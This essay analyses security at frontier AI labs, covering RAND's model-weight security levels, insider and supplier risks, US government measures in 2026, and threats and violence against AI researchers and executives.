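A shared technical standard can also spread weaknesses. In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. It didn't report a breach of Anthropic itself. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, wrote that developers had released fixes for five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of those reported privately still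 had none. Different companies had written the faulty software, so a lab couldn't protect itself just by choosing a careful supplier for one product.

Large labs can do more than small ones about security flaws in their suppliers' products. A supplier is more likely to fix a flaw quickly for a customer that can switch off its product and take a large contract elsewhere. When Anthropic's suppliers fixed the flaws that Cathedral had found, their other customers presumably got the same fixes, including startups that could not have afforded such a test. Until then, those startups were exposed, and few would have known.

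## Security measures at the major labs and outside assessments of them

A breach shows where one defense failed, but judging a lab's overall security requires a standard. The usual one comes from RAND (2024), the study of model weight security that introduced the five security levels. Its team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom held senior jobs at frontier labs.

The levels rate only the protection of model weights. The study leaves out training data, source code and model architecture, partly because an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. A lab could therefore reach a high level and still lose its methods, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the levels to research secrets.

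### How the levels work

RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights and sorts them into nine groups.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks the latest fixes |
| Misusing existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | A hidden backdoor in a security product |
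| Going around the main defenses | 3 | A forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Suppliers | 3 | A vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion or a planted job applicant |

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. In general, a defense against a route belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight routes scored 1 for every attacker except states, so a lab defending only against criminals and insiders can mostly ignore those routes.

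These scores summarize the opinions of experts, who agreed fairly closely about digital attacks but much less about bribery, physical intrusion and suppliers. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The scores may understate what states can do, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

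RAND warns that strength in one group doesn't make up for weakness in another. If each of the nine groups gave a thief a separate 3% chance of success in a year, the overall chance would be 24%. Halving the risk from one group would lower the total only to 23%, and removing that risk entirely would lower it to 22%. Halving the risk from all nine would lower it to 13%. A lab with excellent network security but careless hiring is in much the same position as a lab that reduces the risk from only one group.

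The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Meant to stop | Independent layers of defense | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Access controls, activity logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | Not specified | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive work, outside security reviews |
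| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 2 | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying hard, sweeps for unauthorized devices, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while a model runs, occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

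RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. Meeting SL2 in full therefore gives a lab no assurance against theft by an engineer like Linwei Ding.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and the missing measures might take around five years, until about 2029, to develop and install. The experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

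### Two measures in detail

Two-person approval, which SL3 includes, works well against a lone thief. Suppose 500 employees can open the weights and each has a 0.05% chance of stealing them in a given year, the invented figure used earlier. The chance that at least one of them steals the weights that year is 22%. If the lab requires two people to approve every sensitive action, a theft needs at least two dishonest employees in the same year. The chance of that is 2.6%, and they would also have to find each other. Cutting access to 30 people without requiring a second approval would lower the chance of theft to 1.5%.

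Thieves can still get around the two-person rule. In about two-fifths of CERT's cases, a leader recruited other insiders, and one of the TSMC engineers used a colleague's login. The rule also adds little protection if the second person approves requests without reading them.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. The study suggests a compromise in which researchers use restricted software that lets them run experiments on the model but makes the weights hard to copy.

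Limits on outgoing data protect model weights because the files are so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and its servers can send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying all of it takes 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. The limits don't protect ideas, because a description of a training method might take up 20 kilobytes and could be sent in a fraction of a second.

The experts also disagreed strongly about these limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool, while others said they would severely disrupt legitimate work. A lab with many customers is at a disadvantage because it has to send out more data and so needs a higher limit. If that limit is 100 megabytes a second, the same copy takes under six hours. The lab can set separate limits for separate groups of servers, but a thief who reaches several groups can take a different part of the file from each.

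### Where the labs stand

Before RAND's 2024 study, the labs had begun to promise stronger security for more dangerous models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND found that such policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. It also named eight urgent steps, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and setting up insider-threat programs. Frontier labs had not yet fully adopted these steps, most of which were feasible within about a year.

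Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people trying to give US labs the option of SL5, gave a later estimate in her talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). She thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which SL2 rules out. This was one well-placed person's estimate, and she pointed out that no lab states its level publicly. If she was right, most labs in May 2025 had not yet reached SL3, the level designed to stop insiders.

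Known incidents from before and after her talk are roughly consistent with her estimate. The table compares what the incidents revealed with the measures RAND recommends. It covers office and business systems as well as model weights, and labs may protect the weights better than those other systems.

| Lab | Evidence of a recommended measure | Evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A routine room check that found a hidden recorder (SL3) | Weeks of alleged recording before the check; an automated job that ran newly published outside software |
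| Anthropic | Monitoring that flagged part of Cathedral's test, and payments to outsiders who report flaws (SL2) | A contractor's access to an unreleased model; flaws in purchased software |
| Google | An automated search for unusual access by employees (SL3) | Ding's eleven months of copying in 2022 and 2023 |

Much less is public about xAI and Meta. The main evidence about xAI is the company's own claim that one engineer took its entire source code. RAND cites a 2023 press report that one of Meta's language models had leaked online. A lab with few known incidents may have good security, or fewer outsiders may have tested it.

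SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the lab itself. This standard is hard for Anthropic to meet because it buys software and services from many firms and can improve its own defenses faster than theirs. Both of its 2026 breaches in the table came through suppliers.

The protection each level requires also changes over time, because the levels are defined by what each class of attacker can do. Thiergart noted that in May 2025 someone used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. RAND's scheme treats a plentiful supply of such flaws as a mark of a state attacker. As AI makes them easier to find, criminal groups may gain capabilities like those of the attackers SL4 was designed to stop, and a lab that kept the same defenses would become less secure.

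The labs' own AI agents now have access much like an employee's, and Thiergart argued that security teams should treat them as a new kind of insider.

### What the US government did in 2026

In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to help protect the most advanced AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies." The help could include intelligence about threats, joint exercises in which teams attack a lab's systems, better protection for data centers, and "assisting with personnel vetting."

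The memorandum contains only those four words about vetting a lab's staff. It doesn't specify which employees the government would check, what would disqualify them, or whether they could appeal. Trump addressed the memorandum to the director of the FBI, among other officials, but the passage on partnerships doesn't name the bureau. The clearest public example of the FBI helping the labs collectively is its September warning about Chinese distillation, issued with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted."

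On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which reprints part of an article by two lawyers, adds that officials had earlier raised the idea of barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. The Information reported that they dropped the idea after companies objected.

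Khawam and Schnabel (2026) want the government to publish clear rules for vetting people according to how risky their access is. This is better than a ban because it concentrates checks on the few people with the most sensitive access, which helped in the polygraph example, and doesn't use nationality as a substitute for evidence. It would also tell foreign researchers in advance what would make them lose access.

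On September 29, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to keep their AI tools from getting into other systems in unintended ways. In December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported terms all concern how models behave, and none would have stopped an employee from copying files.

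In October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (A September order had made "super intelligence" the government's term for artificial intelligence.) Under its charter, the force will consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force began work on October 16, so its report to Trump should arrive around mid-February 2027.

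The force has told labs to report security incidents involving their models, calling this a mandatory national security duty. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no account of how anyone would check compliance or punish a company that did not report. An effective rule would have prevented OpenAI from keeping the 2023 intrusion into its systems from the FBI.

After the force's first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that "both commercial espionage and, I would say, state-sponsored espionage are realities." He cited the OpenAI bugging case but did not claim a state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraud, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department creates task force to protect AI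 technologies*.

| US action in 2026 | Force | Personnel vetting |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, June | Orders to agencies; voluntary for companies | Named as one possible form of help |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic, June | Binding for 18 days | None; it shut out all foreign persons |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary | None in the reported terms |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Advice to the president, plus a reporting demand without known penalties | None in the reported charter |
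| Justice Department task force | Coordination of law enforcement | None in the reported announcement |

Some analysts want the government to do much more. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of frontier labs should be a national security responsibility and not a private business decision. A breach can harm the country more than the lab itself, which supports their argument. The Cipher Brief's article proposed making AI and advanced computing an official critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency responsible for helping the companies in it. It also warned that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more than American leaders about models the labs use only internally. A lead agency could serve small labs as well as large ones, whereas agencies choosing partners under NSPM-11 may well start with the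 largest.

### What tighter security costs

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Slower research puts a lab further behind its rivals each year. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a lab whose research runs 10% slower than a rival's, the figure Aschenbrenner used, would need about 11% more computing to match the rival after one year and 37% more after three. For a lab that spends $1 billion on training, that means an extra $110 million by the end of the first year.

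Thiergart thought that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI labs' productivity too much, and that security clearances take too long. She also doubted that the best engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. Many technical staff are not US citizens, she said, and some may be impossible to replace. Her numbers were informal, and her example, that perhaps 70% of xAI's technical staff appeared to be East Asian, is a guess about ethnicity that doesn't establish citizenship.

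Strict rules can also cause leaks by driving people away. In the earlier example, 50 people know a method, 10% leave each year, and a rival hires the first of them after about four months. If unpopular security rules raise departures to 20%, the wait falls to about two months. Compartments still slow leaks overall if they cut the number of people who know each method by more than half. The worst rules are those, such as intrusive monitoring in a lab with open internal files, that annoy everyone without limiting what anyone knows.

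Outside review is harder to reconcile with secrecy. At SL3, RAND recommends giving elite outside testers access to a system's design and code. At SL4, it also recommends that labs restrict details of how they protect the weights and keep third parties out. The White House accord adds auditors. At the invented rate, 50 outsiders with an employee's access would add about 2.5% a year to the chance of an insider theft, and the Mythos breach shows that the outsiders' employers matter too. A lab can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its premises and machines. Shutting reviewers out entirely avoids the risk, but then nobody outside the lab can tell whether its security is good.

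Security measures make whistleblowing harder for an employee who suspects that a lab is hiding a dangerous result. Compartmentalization makes any one person less likely to see enough evidence, and monitoring makes it harder to get documents to someone who can act without being noticed. A system like Google's Facade may not distinguish a worried safety researcher reading another team's files from a thief. SL4 calls for labs to put preventing leaks above their other goals, which could lead managers to treat whistleblowing and theft as the same offense.

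The government's plans rely on companies to report their own incidents. If a company doesn't, an employee may be the only person who can. A lab could give staff a way to contact a designated official who may lawfully receive restricted material, without the security team learning who they are. That would cost little and would remove one motive for taking documents to a journalist.

### Which measures need a large lab

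Many of the most useful measures are cheap, and others are out of reach for a small company.

| A startup of 30 could do it | Mostly practical for a large lab | Probably needs government help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only on servers, never on laptops | A security team on duty at all hours | Intelligence about state hackers' plans |
| Hardware keys for logging in | Elite outside testers with access to design and code | A substitute for security clearances |
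| A short list of people with access | Security staff experienced with state hackers | Tests by teams that can imitate a state |
| Two-person approval during working hours | Data centers with hardware limits on outgoing data | All the measures for SL5 together |

Staffing explains much of the difference. SL2 already calls for qualified security staff to be constantly available. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees once holidays are included. That would be a sixth of a thirty-person startup, though the startup could hire an outside firm or put someone on call. Having two people available at any hour to approve access would take about ten employees, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's staff.

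SL4 may also require changes to how a data center is built, which a startup that rents its chips has little control over. Thiergart expected SL5 to need cooperation between labs, cloud companies and the government, and thought it was unclear whether a lab at that level could serve customers at all. She suggested rewarding labs that reach high levels with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Those rewards favor companies that build their own data centers, so they would widen the gap between large labs and startups.

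Cloud companies could narrow the security gap between large and small labs by building SL4 protections into the computers they rent out. Small labs would then share the cost of hardware limits and guarded buildings, but more of the industry's model weights would depend on the security of the same few suppliers.

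## Violence and threats against AI researchers and executives

RAND recommends personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, but only at its highest security level. That seems too late, given two serious incidents in 2025 and 2026. One man allegedly threatened to kill employees at OpenAI's offices, and another allegedly tried to kill its chief executive, Sam Altman. Neither man seems to have wanted the company's secrets.

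### The threat that locked down OpenAI

On Friday, November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside the office. A member of the communications team had warned on Slack that a man linked to the protest group Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had visited the company's San Francisco sites before, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged*, a forum post that quotes WIRED. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people," and that police warned he could be armed.

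The man, who was 27, disappeared. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him again by the time another member went on trial in 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). A court issued a warrant for the missing man's arrest after he missed a hearing about an earlier protest. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged him over the threat itself, so no court has tested the callers' claims.

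Members of Stop AI said they had called the police about him before the lockdown. The group's protests break the law but have been non-violent. In February 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices, and one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, faced misdemeanor charges carrying up to a year in jail. She planned to argue that the blockade was justified because it might prevent a greater harm. The San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted her. Another member went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days. Lab security teams have good reason to keep in contact with such protesters, who may be the first to notice when someone in their movement turns dangerous.

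### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the same man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Security staff stopped him, and police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

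The suspect in the Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home is Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, from a suburb of Houston. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he was carrying a document that argued against AI, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and purported addresses for several of them. Prosecutors say he also admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman, and emailed a version of it to his former college the same day. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction."

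Federal prosecutors charged the suspect in the attack at Sam Altman's home with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts firebombs as firearms. The state charges are more serious and include two counts of attempted murder, which Gold (2026) reported in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* concern Altman and a security guard who was at the house. SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists arson and explosives charges, and alleges that he traveled from Texas with a gun, a knife, ammunition and a list of targets.

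Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Newsday. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said prosecutors were "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case to win a billionaire's support. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* also reported that the judge ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is released. In July, Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of ordinary prosecution, but the defense wasn't seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

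The main dispute is over his state of mind, which matters much more for his sentence than for a lab's security, because a mentally ill person with a list of addresses is still a danger to the people on it.

Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

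Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, and OpenAI said the shot had nothing to do with Altman, according to Fox News' *Two arrested possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026). The shooting shouldn't count as an attack on the AI industry, though a tally compiled from headlines could easily include it.

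### Who gets protection

In filings covering 2024, Meta disclosed more than $20 million for the security of Mark Zuckerberg and his family, and Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed about $8 million for Sundar Pichai. US securities rules require companies to disclose such benefits only for a handful of top executives, so the filings don't show whether senior researchers also have guards.

Few researchers could have protection on that scale. Guarding the 50 people who know a valuable method at $8 million each would cost $400 million a year. But most of them need less protection than Pichai. If a lab with 3,000 employees spent $10,000 a year on each for home alarms, help removing addresses from public websites, and a number to call at night, the total would be $30 million, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. A startup of 30 would pay $300,000.

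The alleged document listed chief executives and investors, not researchers, but the November threat was against employees in general. OpenAI could protect them that afternoon by keeping them indoors, but that would not protect a researcher who is followed home.

### Threats meant to extract something

Moreno-Gama allegedly wanted to kill people and stop AI. A thief who wanted model weights would need his victim alive and able to hand them over. No one is publicly known to have tried to coerce someone at a frontier lab into doing this, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on people who hold cryptocurrency.

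Whoever has the private key to a cryptocurrency account can empty it within minutes, and no bank can reverse the transfer, so a person who holds the key alone is a target for kidnappers. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing such keys, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom, before police freed him. Criminals, like governments, can also put pressure on people through their relatives. In May 2025 masked men in Paris tried to drag the daughter and grandson of another cryptocurrency executive into a van, and passers-by helped drive them off.

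Labs can make model weights much less attractive to a kidnapper. If a lab limits how fast data can leave its servers, copying a model can take weeks, and the kidnapper would have to keep a coerced engineer going to work, or explain his absence, the whole time. Shared control helps more, because if no single person can release the weights, threatening one person is not enough to get them.

Labs use two-person approval mainly against dishonest employees, but it also works against coercion because no one can act alone. The table assumes that each person a thief threatens has a 50% chance of giving in without raising the alarm.

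| What the thief wants | People he must coerce | Chance that all of them comply quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that one person can release | 1 | 50% |
| Weights that need two approvals | 2 | 25% |
| Weights that need three approvals | 3 | 13% |
| A method that one person can explain in full | 1 | 50% |
| A method divided among three teams | 3 | 13% |

Suppose each kidnapping costs a thief $10 million, counting the risk of prison, and has a 50% chance of working, and the model weights are worth $30 million to him. If one person controls the weights, he expects to gain $5 million. If two people must approve access, he has to kidnap both and expects to lose $12.5 million. A state with the same costs and odds that values the weights at $1 billion would expect to gain even if the lab required four approvals, and to lose only if it required at least five. Shared control therefore deters criminals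 much more than it deters states.

A rule that several people must approve access protects staff from coercion only if the thief knows about it beforehand, since a thief may not believe a victim who truthfully says "I can't do it alone." A lab should therefore publicize that it requires several approvers but keep their names secret. The approvers should also live apart. Researchers around San Francisco often share flats, and two approvers who live together can be threatened in one break-in. A lab with offices in London and California can require one approval from each, which a startup in a single room can't do. If one administrator can switch the approval system off, a thief needs to coerce only that person, as with the sole holder of a cryptocurrency key.

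None of this protects an algorithmic secret that someone remembers. Each of the 50 people who know a method can explain it without anyone's permission, and a thief can target whichever one seems most frightened or has the most vulnerable family. Dividing the method among teams would help, as the last row of the table suggests, but whoever combines the parts into a training run usually has to understand them all.

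Secrets that researchers remember are slightly protected because a thief can't easily check them. He can run stolen weights and see at once whether they work, but to test a method he has to train a model, and a frightened researcher might leave out a detail, on purpose or not. What a captive remembers also goes out of date quickly. However, both limits give a patient state reasons to hold several people and keep questioning them.

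### When a state wants the experts dead

The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists is the best-known modern case of a state targeting a small group of experts. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the country's nuclear program and wounded a fifth. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the leader of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. In June 2025, Israel openly killed at least a dozen more in airstrikes.

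The killings before 2025 didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium. Iran began enriching to 20% the month after the first killing in 2010, and to 60%, close to weapons grade, less than five months after Fakhrizadeh died. A diplomatic agreement in 2015 had a far larger effect on the stockpile, cutting it by about 98%. But the uranium figures can't show how fast enrichment would have advanced if the scientists had lived. They also don't cover weapon design, which outsiders can't measure and which probably depended on fewer people.

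Enrichment continued because it relied on thousands of machines and many trained operators, so other people could take over. Likewise, if 50 people at a large AI lab know a method and five die, 45 can still use it, whereas a five-person startup might lose it altogether. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI would probably get more from attacking data centers or power supplies. Attacks on researchers could still do harm beyond the deaths if fear led others to resign or refuse to join a lab that had become a military target. That is more likely if a government openly turns a lab into a strategic project.

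### Guards, fame and one city

OpenAI's size helped during the April attack, when guards at its office held off a man with kerosene until the police came, but its fame probably drew him there. A student in Texas is unlikely to have heard of the chief executive of a thirty-person startup. If the industry were made up of fifty such companies, there would be fifty chief executives to protect instead of five, but most would need little protection because nobody would be looking for them.

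Concentration therefore seems to direct this kind of violence at a few people whose companies can afford to guard them. It protects other staff less, since they work in well-known buildings and may be easy to find online. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked two places about three miles apart in a single night. Had Altman lived in another city, a lone attacker would have had to choose one target or travel to the second while police were looking for him. Breaking up the companies wouldn't put the targets farther apart unless some of the resulting companies moved.

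A well-known researcher who leaves a large lab to found a new one may be more exposed to violence, because he is still well known but no longer has a guarded building, a security team, or colleagues who would notice within an hour that something was wrong. He may also be the only person who can release the new company's model weights. A founder can fix that on the first day by giving a second person, ideally in another city, the power to veto any copying of the weights.
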